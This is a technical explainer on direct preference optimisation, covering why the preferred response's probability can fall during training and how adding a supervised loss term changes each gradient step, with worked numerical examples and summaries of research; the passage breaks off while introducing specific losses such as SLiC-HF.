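# Regularising the preferred response in preference optimisation: supervised losses, penalties and their effect on training

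## Preference optimisation, and why the preferred response can become less likely

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. A human or machine annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training shifts the model towards that answer and away from the other. Developers usually apply it late, once a model can write fluently and follow instructions. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), widens the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. This gap can widen even while the better answer becomes less likely, so many researchers add a term to the training loss to keep the better answer's probability from falling.

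### How a model scores a response

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text written so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

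$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.3, has a log-probability of roughly −120. Any particular long text is extremely unlikely, even a very good one, so a log-probability is meaningful only in comparison with another. A difference of 10 between two log-probabilities corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability.

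Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to change these numbers. It takes prompts with good responses and minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each response. Each step makes the target response more likely, and since probabilities sum to one, other responses must become less likely overall. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response during this stage. The target's log-probability rose throughout. A worse answer to the same prompt was left out of training, but its log-probability also rose slightly at first, because it resembled the target, and later fell.

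A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ ($w$ for winner, $l$ for loser). It identifies the worse response, which is information that supervised fine-tuning does not use.

### The DPO loss and its blind spot

Before DPO, the standard way to use such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a separate reward model, which gives each response a score $r(x, y)$. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that $y_w$ is preferred to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. They then train the language model to maximise this reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model as it was when this training began.

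Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. The second stage has a known best solution, in which the ideal model multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a normalising sum $Z(x)$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

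Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it runs over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference. What remains of each reward is the implicit reward, which compares the trained model $\pi_\theta$ with the reference model:

$$\hat r(y) = \beta \left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

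The DPO loss, averaged over all pairs, depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, the reward margin:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\right)$$

The price of the cancellation is that the loss contains no information about the level of either probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, wrote this in a general form that covers DPO and several of its relatives:

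$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is a convex function that decreases around the starting point. Its argument is the margin, which is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's. The reference model is fixed during training, so it only shifts $\ell$ horizontally by a constant for each pair.

A made-up example shows that the loss can fall by the same amount whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −100 under both the model and the reference, and β is 0.1. In one training run, the chosen response rises to −85 and the rejected one falls to −115. In another, the chosen response falls to −120 and the rejected one to −150. In both runs, the log-probability margin reaches 30, the reward margin reaches 3, and the loss drops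 from 0.69 to 0.05. But in the second run, the chosen response becomes nearly 500 million times less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes the general point that two models can improve the same objective while redistributing probability in very different ways.

DPO can make the chosen response less likely even though every step includes a push to make it more likely. Each step follows the gradient of the chosen log-probability minus that of the rejected one, scaled by a positive factor, so the upward and downward pushes have equal weight. But both act on the same parameters, so each push also changes the probability of the other response. Researchers call this dependence gradient entanglement.

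### A minimum that rewards the wrong answer

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. It has no prompt and only three possible responses, a, b and c. The data contain one pair, in which a is preferred to b, so c never appears.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
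| One minimum of the DPO loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Because the reference model gives a and b equal probability, it cancels out of the loss, leaving $\log(1 + (\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta)$. This reaches its minimum of zero when b has probability zero and a has any nonzero probability. The remaining probability can go to c, the worst response. In the solution shown, c has half the probability, and the average true reward has fallen from 0.675 under the reference model to 0.5. A model that gives a only 0.1 and c the other 0.9 minimises the loss equally well. If the objective also includes $\log \pi(a)$, the only solution gives a all the probability.

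The example originated in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* by Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024). In their version, the reference model gives the third response zero probability, yet a policy that minimises the DPO loss can give it 0.9. Exact optimisation of the older reinforcement-learning objective cannot produce this result, because its solution multiplies each reference probability by a factor, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to narrow coverage, because no preference pair contains the third response and so none constrains its probability. In their small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23.

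The result also does not depend on having three responses. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions about the data, a model minimises the DPO loss if and only if it gives the rejected responses zero probability and the chosen ones a nonzero probability, however small.

These results describe where the loss is lowest, but training does not necessarily reach every such point. If each response in the three-response example had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise a's score, lower b's by the same amount and leave c's unchanged, so a would end up with nearly all the probability. Razin and colleagues similarly prove that, for a single pair of one-token responses, the chosen token's probability never falls if training cannot change the network's internal representation of the prompt. Real training does change that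 representation. The loss therefore allows the preferred response to become less likely, but whether training moves that way depends on the network's shared parameters.

### Likelihood displacement in one-word answers

Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for cases where training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same, and catastrophic if those responses are substantially worse or mean the opposite.

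Earlier work had attributed the fall in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the preceding fine-tuning stage. Razin and colleagues tested whether it still occurs when nearly all of these factors are removed. Each of their prompts gave the model a statement and asked whether it would say such a thing, to be answered in a single token. They briefly fine-tuned three models on suitable answers, then ran DPO for 100 steps on one prompt with one pair of tokens. They repeated this with ten different prompts and discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step, so that unstable optimisation could not explain the result.

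| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Notable gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

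As the last column shows, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen word, such as lowercase "yes", when the two tokens were opposites, but some of it went to words with the opposite meaning when they were near-synonyms. Chosen tokens also lost probability when the researchers skipped the fine-tuning stage, and when they replaced DPO with IPO, a related loss with a different curve.

The falls are the largest drops between any two steps of a run, so they include dips from which the model recovered. Five steps into training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers in all eight runs that the researchers kept. By step 25 it had left that list, and "no" with a space in front had gained 0.90. For Gemma-2B the chosen "No" finished 0.84 above its starting probability, and Llama-3-8B's "Sure"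 finished 0.86 above, so by the start-to-end definition neither case counts as displacement after 100 steps. Llama-3-8B's "Yes" did not recover, but it lost probability to "yes". The experiments establish that a model trained on one prompt with one-token responses can swing towards the opposite answer while the loss falls steadily, but they are weaker evidence that it stays there.

Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely because of how the model scores tokens, which is by comparing its internal state with each token's vector. For one-token pairs, Razin and colleagues show that another token gains more when its vector aligns more closely with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, and the subtraction removes much of what they share, so the remaining direction may have little to do with "No". Across the models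 and pairs the researchers tested, the larger part of this difference was at right angles to the chosen token's own vector.

### The squeezing effect

Long responses add another mechanism, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax. When a training step only pushes down the probability of one token, that token's score falls. In the simple classifier they analyse, every other token's score rises by the step size times its own current probability, so likely tokens gain a lot and unlikely ones almost nothing.

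If four tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.09, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and training pushes down the last one with a step size of 1, the first token's score rises by 0.90 and the second's by 0.09. After the softmax, the first token's probability is about 0.953, the second's 0.042 and the third's 0.004. Almost all of the first token's gain came from the second and third tokens, because the fourth had only 0.0001 to lose. The second token's probability has more than halved, even if it is the token the chosen response needs at that point.

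Ren and Sutherland prove that when training pushes down a rejected token, that token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains it. When one token has most of the probability, all the others tend to become less likely, and the effect is stronger the less likely the rejected token was before the update. These conditions are common in off-policy DPO, where the pairs come from people or another model and the model being trained was unlikely to write the rejected text.

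They then looked for the effect in language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones, paraphrases of both and unrelated sentences all ended up less likely. To see where the probability had gone, they went through the chosen responses and recorded the model's most probable next token at each position. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data), faster than that of the chosen responses had risen during supervised fine-tuning. These tokens reflect what the model already tended to produce and need not form a good answer. They suspect that this shift in probability is one source of the repetitive text that such models sometimes produce.

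If the problem comes from lowering the probability of text that is already unlikely, making the rejected responses more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland included the rejected responses in the supervised stage, then ran DPO as usual. The probabilities of the other responses fell more slowly, which supports this explanation. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against the ordinary pipeline before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, it won 60% after four epochs.

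As Ren and Sutherland say, their theory covers only the downward push. Where the chosen and rejected responses share the same preceding text, the upward push on the chosen token cancels the squeezing. This is true of every one-token experiment above, so squeezing cannot explain those results. It can occur only after the two responses diverge.

A further objection, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, is that an effect derived for one update need not persist through a whole training run. They measured, at earlier checkpoints, whether each half of the DPO gradient moved the model towards the answers it gave at the end of training. On prompts like those in training, most of the movement towards those answers came from the push on the chosen response. On prompts from another dataset, the push on the rejected response moved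 the model away from those answers early in training and towards them later. Removing that push early also lowered win rates, so it was useful. The single-update theory is a poor guide to the finished model's answers, although the favourite-token measurements do span a full run and are hard to explain without something like squeezing.

### When a falling probability matters

A fall in the preferred response's probability often does not matter much. An open question has thousands of acceptable answers, so the model is no worse if probability moves from the exact wording in the dataset to paraphrases or better answers. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO and similar methods have repeatedly improved general instruction following, which suggests that this displacement is often harmless for such tasks.

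A drop in the chosen log-probability does not by itself show whether training has harmed the model, because it occurs in both benign and catastrophic cases. Telling them apart requires examining what the model now generates instead.

A fall in the chosen response's probability is more worrying when few answers are acceptable, because the lost probability is then more likely to move to unacceptable ones. It is also more worrying if it never levels off. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses towards zero, and a model in that state mostly writes text that annotators never compared.

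*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats displacement as a critical problem for this family of methods, and cites work linking it to pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly. Such pairs are common when developers train an already cautious model to refuse dangerous requests, because both sampled answers are often refusals. Razin and colleagues found that DPO made models refuse less in that setting.

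## How a term on the preferred response changes each training step

Whether a training step raises or lowers the probability of the chosen response depends largely on the squared lengths of the chosen and rejected responses' gradients and on the inner product between those gradients. Adding a supervised term on the chosen response changes how these quantities are weighted. The term pushes up the probability of the chosen response, but it also pushes up that of the rejected response when the two gradients point in similar directions.

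### One step of plain DPO

The gradient of a response's log-probability is a vector with one entry per model parameter. It points in the direction that raises the log-probability fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction. Let $g_w$ be the gradient for the chosen response and $g_l$ the gradient for the rejected one. If a training step changes the parameters by a small vector $\delta$, the chosen log-probability changes by roughly the inner product $g_w \cdot \delta$, and the rejected log-probability by roughly $g_l \cdot \delta$.

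For a single pair, one step of gradient descent on the DPO loss with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters by

$$\eta \beta c\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad c = \sigma\left(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\right).$$

The sigmoid factor $c$ equals 0.5 at the start of training, when both implicit rewards are zero, and shrinks towards zero as the reward margin grows. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) treats the product $\beta c$ as part of a learning rate that the loss adjusts for each pair.

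Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive what this step does to each response:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx \eta\beta c\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx \eta\beta c\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

Gradient entanglement comes from the inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$, which appears in both lines. If it is zero, each response moves as if the other were absent. If it is negative, pushing the rejected response down also pushes the chosen one up. If it is positive, pushing the rejected response down also pushes the chosen one down, and pushing the chosen one up also pushes the rejected one up. The chosen response rises only while the inner product is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected response falls only while it is smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$.

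Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, $\eta\beta c\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. A small step therefore never lowers the log-probability of the chosen response while raising that of the rejected one. Apart from borderline cases, either the chosen log-probability rises and the rejected one falls, as intended, or both fall and the rejected one falls further, or both rise and the chosen one rises further.

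These conditions also show that similar gradients alone cannot make the chosen response less likely. The inner product is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the chosen response falls exactly when

$$\cos(g_w, g_l) > \frac{\|g_w\|}{\|g_l\|}.$$

If the gradients have equal length, the right-hand side is 1, which no cosine can exceed. The chosen response can become less likely only when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is longer. If the chosen gradient is sufficiently longer instead, both responses become more likely.

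### Giving the two responses different weights

Yuan and colleagues extend the calculation to a family of losses that includes DPO, many of its relatives and versions with an extra term on the chosen response:

$$L = -\left[m\left(h_w(\log \pi(y_w)) - h_l(\log \pi(y_l))\right) + \Lambda(\log \pi(y_w))\right]$$

Here $m$, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are functions that differ from method to method, and $\Lambda$ is the extra term. In DPO, $h_w$ and $h_l$ multiply a log-probability by β, $m$ is a log-sigmoid shifted by a constant from the reference model, and $\Lambda$ is absent. Differentiating the general loss gives a step of $\eta(d_w g_w - d_l g_l)$, where the chosen weight and the rejected weight are

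$$d_w = m' h_w' + \Lambda', \qquad d_l = m' h_l'.$$

The primes denote derivatives. For DPO, both weights equal $\beta c$. Adding the supervised term $-\alpha \log \pi(y_w)$ makes $\Lambda'$ equal to α, so the chosen weight becomes $\beta c + \alpha$ and the rejected weight stays at $\beta c$. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same sum. If the code averages the supervised term over the response's tokens, α divided by the response length replaces α.

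The directions $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the same for every loss in this family. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026) likewise finds that diverse preference objectives share their local update directions and differ only in scalar weights. For a single pair, a supervised term therefore increases the weight on $g_w$ without adding a new direction, and another method that produced the same two weights would take the same step.

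With unequal weights, the changes become

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx \eta\left(d_w\|g_w\|^2 - d_l\langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx \eta\left(d_w\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - d_l\|g_l\|^2\right)$$

and the two conditions depend on the weight ratio $d_w/d_l$:

$$\text{chosen rises:}\quad \langle g_w, g_l\rangle < \frac{d_w}{d_l}\|g_w\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{rejected falls:}\quad \frac{d_w}{d_l}\langle g_w, g_l\rangle < \|g_l\|^2$$

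A supervised term raises the ratio above 1, which relaxes the condition for the chosen response. Yuan and colleagues emphasise this effect when they discuss supervised terms. When the inner product is positive, the term also tightens the condition for the rejected response, because a push along $g_w$ raises the probability of both responses. When the inner product is negative, the added push lowers the probability of the rejected response further.

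Other design choices also change the ratio. SimPO, a relative of DPO that divides each log-probability by the length of the response, has a ratio of $|y_l|/|y_w|$. If the rejected response is twice as long as the chosen one, the ratio is 2 even without a supervised term. The ratio falls to one half if the chosen response is twice as long, and the inner product must then be more favourable than under DPO for the chosen response's probability to rise.

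### A worked example

Suppose that at the start of training the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses have lengths 10 and 15, with an inner product of 120. Their cosine is then 0.8, which exceeds the ratio of their lengths, 0.67. With β at 0.1 and $c$ at 0.5, the weight on the rejected response is 0.05.

Under plain DPO, the chosen log-probability changes by 0.05 × (100 − 120) = −1 times the step size, and the rejected log-probability by 0.05 × (120 − 225) = −5.25 times the step size. Both responses become less likely, but the margin between them grows. The table shows how a supervised term changes this step. The effective weight is the term's weight on the log-probability of the whole response, and the last three columns give changes in units of the step size.

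| Effective weight | Weight ratio | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 1 | −1.00 | −5.25 | +4.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 0 | −4.05 | +4.05 |
| 0.02 | 1.4 | +1.00 | −2.85 | +3.85 |
| 0.044 | 1.875 | +3.38 | 0 | +3.38 |
| 0.10 | 3 | +9.00 | +6.75 | +2.25 |
| 0.21 | 5.25 | +20.25 | +20.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 21 | +99.00 | +114.75 | −15.75 |

The chosen response starts to rise once the weight ratio passes 120/100 = 1.2, at an effective weight of 0.01. Above a ratio of 225/120 = 1.875, or an effective weight of about 0.044, the rejected response rises too, but by less than the chosen one. Above a ratio of 5.25, or an effective weight of about 0.21, the rejected response rises more than the chosen one, so the margin shrinks and the update works against the preference label.

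The shrinking margin in this example follows from a general result. A supervised term with effective weight α changes the margin by an extra $\eta\alpha(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle)$. This amount is negative exactly when the inner product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which is also the condition under which plain DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response. The supervised term therefore slows the margin's growth for any pair that is displaced in a given step. For other pairs, it speeds up that growth or leaves it unchanged.

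For a single pair, some weight moves both responses the right way unless the two gradients are exactly parallel. When the inner product is positive, the suitable ratios run from $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle/\|g_w\|^2$ to $\|g_l\|^2/\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$, and the upper limit is $1/\cos^2$ times the lower one. That factor is 1.56 at a cosine of 0.8, as in the example, but only 1.11 at 0.95. The more closely aligned the gradients are, the more precisely a developer would have to set α, and the suitable range differs from pair to pair.

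For some pairs, every suitable ratio is below 1. If the example's gradient lengths were swapped, so that the chosen response had the longer gradient, plain DPO would make both responses more likely. Making the rejected response less likely would require a ratio below 100/120, or 0.83, which means putting more weight on it. A supervised term would make the rejected response's probability rise faster. This matters most when training is meant to stop the model from producing the rejected text.

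Whether the code sums or averages the supervised loss over tokens matters as much as the value of α. Cho and colleagues point out that with the common settings of β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised part of the chosen weight is at least ten times the DPO part when the loss is summed. At the start of training, when $c$ is 0.5, it is twenty times as large, which gives the weight ratio of 21 in the table's last row. If the code instead averages the loss over a response of 100 tokens, the same α has an effective weight of 0.01, the smallest nonzero value in the table. Two experiments that both report a coefficient of 1 may therefore differ a hundredfold in the weight they give the supervised loss. The supervised part also grows relative to the DPO part during training, because $c$ shrinks while α stays fixed.

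These figures are first-order approximations for plain gradient descent. Most language-model training uses optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's gradient and carry over momentum from earlier steps. Rescaling changes the gradients' lengths and inner products, and momentum mixes in the gradients of other pairs, so thresholds computed from raw gradients would only roughly predict how training with these optimisers behaves.

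### The same result in continuous time

Razin and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the chosen response through gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the steps are infinitely small and the parameters follow a smooth curve. They consider a single pair whose two responses begin with different tokens. Let $\mathcal{E}(\theta)$ be the rate at which the original preference loss would change the chosen log-probability if the model had parameters $\theta$. With a supervised term of weight α, they prove that

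$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y_w) = \mathcal{E}(\theta) + \alpha\|g_w\|^2.$$

The added term is never negative, so at any given point the supervised loss never lowers the chosen response's probability. Whether it is enough to stop that probability from falling depends on $\mathcal{E}$. In the worked example, $\mathcal{E}$ is −1 and $\|g_w\|^2$ is 100, so the probability stops falling at an α of 0.01, as before.

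Their second result covers losses that multiply the two log-probabilities by different factors, $\lambda^+$ for the chosen and $\lambda^-$ for the rejected response, before comparing them. SimPO is one such loss. DPOP is another while its penalty is active, which happens when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. For these losses, the rate is a positive multiple of $\mathcal{E}$ plus a multiple of $\|g_w\|^2$ that has the same sign as $\lambda^+ - \lambda^-$. A larger factor on the chosen response therefore has the same kind of effect as a supervised term, and a smaller one has the opposite effect.

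Neither result concerns the rejected response. By the same chain rule, a supervised term adds $\alpha\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ to the rate of change of the rejected response's log-probability. This is usually positive for similar responses, so the trade-off in a single step also appears in continuous time.

The equations also compare two losses at the same parameters, but a run with a supervised term soon has different parameters from a run without one. Along the regularised run's path, $\mathcal{E}$ could be more negative than it would have been without the term. The result explains why the term helps at each moment, but it does not prove that the chosen response ends training with a higher probability than it would under plain DPO.

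### Why similar responses have similar gradients

A response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so its gradient is a sum of token gradients. Text shared by the two responses contributes similar terms to both gradients. Yuan and colleagues find, in simplified models, that the inner product of the two gradients grows as the responses share more tokens. They also find that it can be large and positive even when the inner products between individual token gradients are small or negative. An earlier version of the work, *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024), includes a theorem on responses that differ in exactly one token.

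The reason is easiest to see when training changes only the model's last layer, which turns an internal state $h$ into token scores. The gradient of a token's log-probability is then the outer product of its error vector and $h$. In the error vector, the token's own entry is one minus its probability, and every other token's entry is the negative of that other token's probability. The inner product of two token gradients is therefore the inner product of their error vectors times the inner product of their internal states.

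Take two responses with the same beginning, one differing word and the same ending:

- The tokens of the shared beginning have identical contexts and targets, so their gradients are the same in both responses and cancel from the DPO step.
- At the differing word, the context is still identical but the targets compete. If the model gives each of the two words a probability of one half, the error vectors are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions. DPO raises one word and lowers the other, as intended.
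- In the shared ending, the targets are the same and the contexts nearly so. The gradients mostly agree, and DPO pushes the same words up in one context and down in an almost identical one.

An invented example shows how the ending can outweigh the word that differs between the two responses. It ignores the beginning and assumes that internal states have length 1, that states at different positions are unrelated, and that corresponding states in the two endings have an inner product of 0.9. The ending has 20 tokens, and at every position the model splits its probability between two candidates. Each ending token has a probability of 0.5 after either word. The gradients from the differing word alone have a cosine of −1, but including the ending raises the cosine to 0.81. The preferred response still becomes more likely and the other less likely, because their gradients have the same length.

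Now suppose that the chosen word makes the ending easy to predict, so each ending token has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word but still 0.5 after the rejected word. The error vectors in the chosen ending shrink to (0.1, −0.1), and those in the rejected ending remain (0.5, −0.5). The squared chosen gradient is now 0.9, the squared rejected gradient is 10.5 and the inner product is 1.3. Since 1.3 exceeds 0.9, plain DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response. In units of $\eta\beta c$, the log-probability of the differing word rises by 1.0, but that of each ending token falls by 0.07, for a total fall of 1.4 across the ending.

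A weight ratio above 1.44 would make this chosen response more likely as a whole, mainly by raising the probability of the differing word still further, since the ending tokens have small gradients of their own. The ending tokens would keep losing probability until the ratio passed 4.5. A supervised term can therefore keep a response's total likelihood from falling while some of its tokens become less likely. Token-level measurements suggest that this distinction matters in practice. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of likelihood displacement to outlier tokens that sharply lower the likelihood of the response. Adding a regulariser that exploits low-likelihood tokens kept chosen responses about as likely throughout DPO training as at the start.

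The 2024 version tests the effect of shared text on GPT-2, a small early language model, with a sentiment-labelling task. The two answers carry opposite sentiment labels, and in some runs a short or long shared suffix follows the label. In theory, the gradients of the two full answers should agree more as the shared text gets longer, even though the model needs to learn only the label. The experiments support this, but the gradient conditions still held with both suffixes, so the runs do not show the similarity becoming strong enough to reverse the chosen response's direction. This fits the calculation above, in which a shared ending brings the cosine close to 1 without harm as long as the two gradients have similar lengths.

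The chosen response's log-probability can also fall when the two responses share no words. Razin and colleagues show that for one-token responses such as "No" and "Never", it falls faster the more closely the chosen token's vector aligns with the rejected token's. This happens through changes in the model's internal state, which the last-layer analysis above leaves out.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues replace the full gradients with a cheaper quantity. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal states over the positions of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

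$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

The score has the same form as the test for whether the chosen response's probability falls under DPO, but uses summed internal states in place of gradients. To check it, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, by this score. They took subsets of 512 pairs around the lowest, middle and highest scores and at the two quartiles, trained a separate model on each with DPO, and measured how the chosen responses' average log-probability changed. It fell more on subsets with higher scores and rose on the lowest-scoring ones. Ranking the same data by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict this fall, known as displacement. The chosen responses became more likely in almost every subset selected by edit distance.

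This result limits what the one-token theorem can explain. Word overlap makes gradients similar in a controlled setting, but it poorly predicts which pairs cause problems in ordinary preference data. The score also reflects the mismatch in length that a fall requires. The rejected response is often longer in high-scoring pairs because internal states nearly always have positive inner products with one another, and a longer rejected response adds more of them to $\langle H_w, H_l\rangle$. Unlikely text can also create a mismatch because its error vectors are larger. *Gradient-Gated DPO* describes a related pattern in which training disproportionately suppresses regions that already have low probability.

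### From one pair to a whole dataset

A training step usually averages over many pairs, and each pair's gradients can change the probabilities of every other pair's responses. A theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) predicts that one DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins more of its comparisons in the data than the current model implies. At the start of training the model implies even odds for every pair, so the probability of a response that always wins should rise. But the formula includes only the response's own gradient, squared, and omits the inner products with the gradients of other responses.

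Kim and colleagues tested the effect of training without a term on the preferred response. After one step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. A response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely, although it was not in the training data. After one step on a full set of pairs, however, many preferred responses became less likely. The researchers attribute this to correlations in meaning between responses to different prompts.

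Razin and colleagues derive exactly how other preference pairs affect the probability of a prompt's preferred response when responses are one token long. A pair that rejects the preferred token tends to lower its probability. A pair about entirely different tokens can also lower it if the model represents the two prompts similarly, as it nearly always does, and the other pair's chosen token is already more likely than its rejected one on the first prompt. Training then shifts probability on the first prompt towards the other pair's chosen token.

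The same complication applies to a supervised term. For one pair, the term adds $\alpha\|g_w\|^2$, which cannot be negative, to the chosen log-probability. In a batch, it also adds $\alpha$ times the inner products between this response's gradient and those of all the other chosen responses. These inner products are positive where the responses involve similar behaviour, such as the same format, and can be negative where they conflict. The term is therefore guaranteed to help only when a pair is considered alone, and in a batch the average chosen log-probability can rise while those of particular responses fall.

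### Both responses in full training runs

Yuan and colleagues tracked chosen and rejected log-probabilities through full runs on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts that people had compared in pairs. With DPO, the margin grew on both models they tested. The chosen and rejected summaries both became more likely overall on Mistral 7B, especially towards the end of training, while both became less likely on Llama 3 8B. These are the two unintended outcomes that the equations allow, and they occurred here with the same loss and dataset. The Mistral result may depend on the particular run, since Yuan and colleagues write, when discussing a wider comparison of algorithms, that both log-probabilities tend to fall under DPO.

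Four methods in that comparison have an explicit term on the chosen response. CPO drops the reference model from the DPO loss and adds a supervised term. SLiC-HF adds a supervised term to a loss that has no effect once the margin exceeds a set threshold, and RRHF adds one to a similar loss on log-probabilities averaged over tokens. DPOP adds its penalty instead of a supervised term. All four methods raised the chosen log-probability on both models, as expected from the conditions.

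The researchers used a supervised weight of 1 and, where it applied, a β of 0.1. The formulas they list for the three losses with supervised terms then imply very different weight ratios:

| Method | Chosen weight | Rejected weight | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, both responses equally likely | 1.05 | 0.05 | 21 |
| SLiC-HF, margin below its threshold | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| RRHF, both responses 30 tokens long, rejected one more likely | 1.03 | 0.03 | 31 |

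Once the margin in SLiC-HF or RRHF is large enough, the weight on the rejected response drops to zero and only the supervised term remains, so the step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response.

Yuan and colleagues report that the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected summaries rose and fell together under every algorithm they tried. In their plots for Mistral 7B, for example, both lie between roughly −100 and −60 under RRHF, compared with roughly −150 to −130 under DPO. The supervised term raised the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected summaries, as the equations predict when the gradients are aligned and the weight ratio is large.

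Two features of these runs make it hard to say how much of the rise comes from entanglement in preference training itself. The models had not gone through supervised fine-tuning first, so they also had to learn how to write this kind of summary from the added term. Learning this makes any reasonable summary more likely, including the rejected one, much as a worse answer gained probability early in the fine-tuning runs that Ren and Sutherland tracked. CPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF also differ from DPO in more than the supervised term, since none of them uses a reference model and two of them stop pushing the margin wider once a pair is correctly ordered. Isolating the term's effect requires runs that keep the preference loss fixed and change only α.

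## Adding a supervised loss on the preferred response: variants, weights and results

Two groups have each trained on the same preference pairs with and without a supervised term, one on machine translation and the other on school mathematics, and the term helped considerably in both cases. How far these results carry over to other methods depends partly on how the loss is defined, because losses that look similar can give the supervised term very different amounts of influence. This section therefore starts with the formulas.

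### Five losses that contain the term

SLiC-HF appeared in the same month as DPO, in May 2023. In the form that Yuan and colleagues tested, its loss is

$$L = \max\left(0,\ \delta - \log \pi(y_w) + \log \pi(y_l)\right) - \alpha \log \pi(y_w).$$

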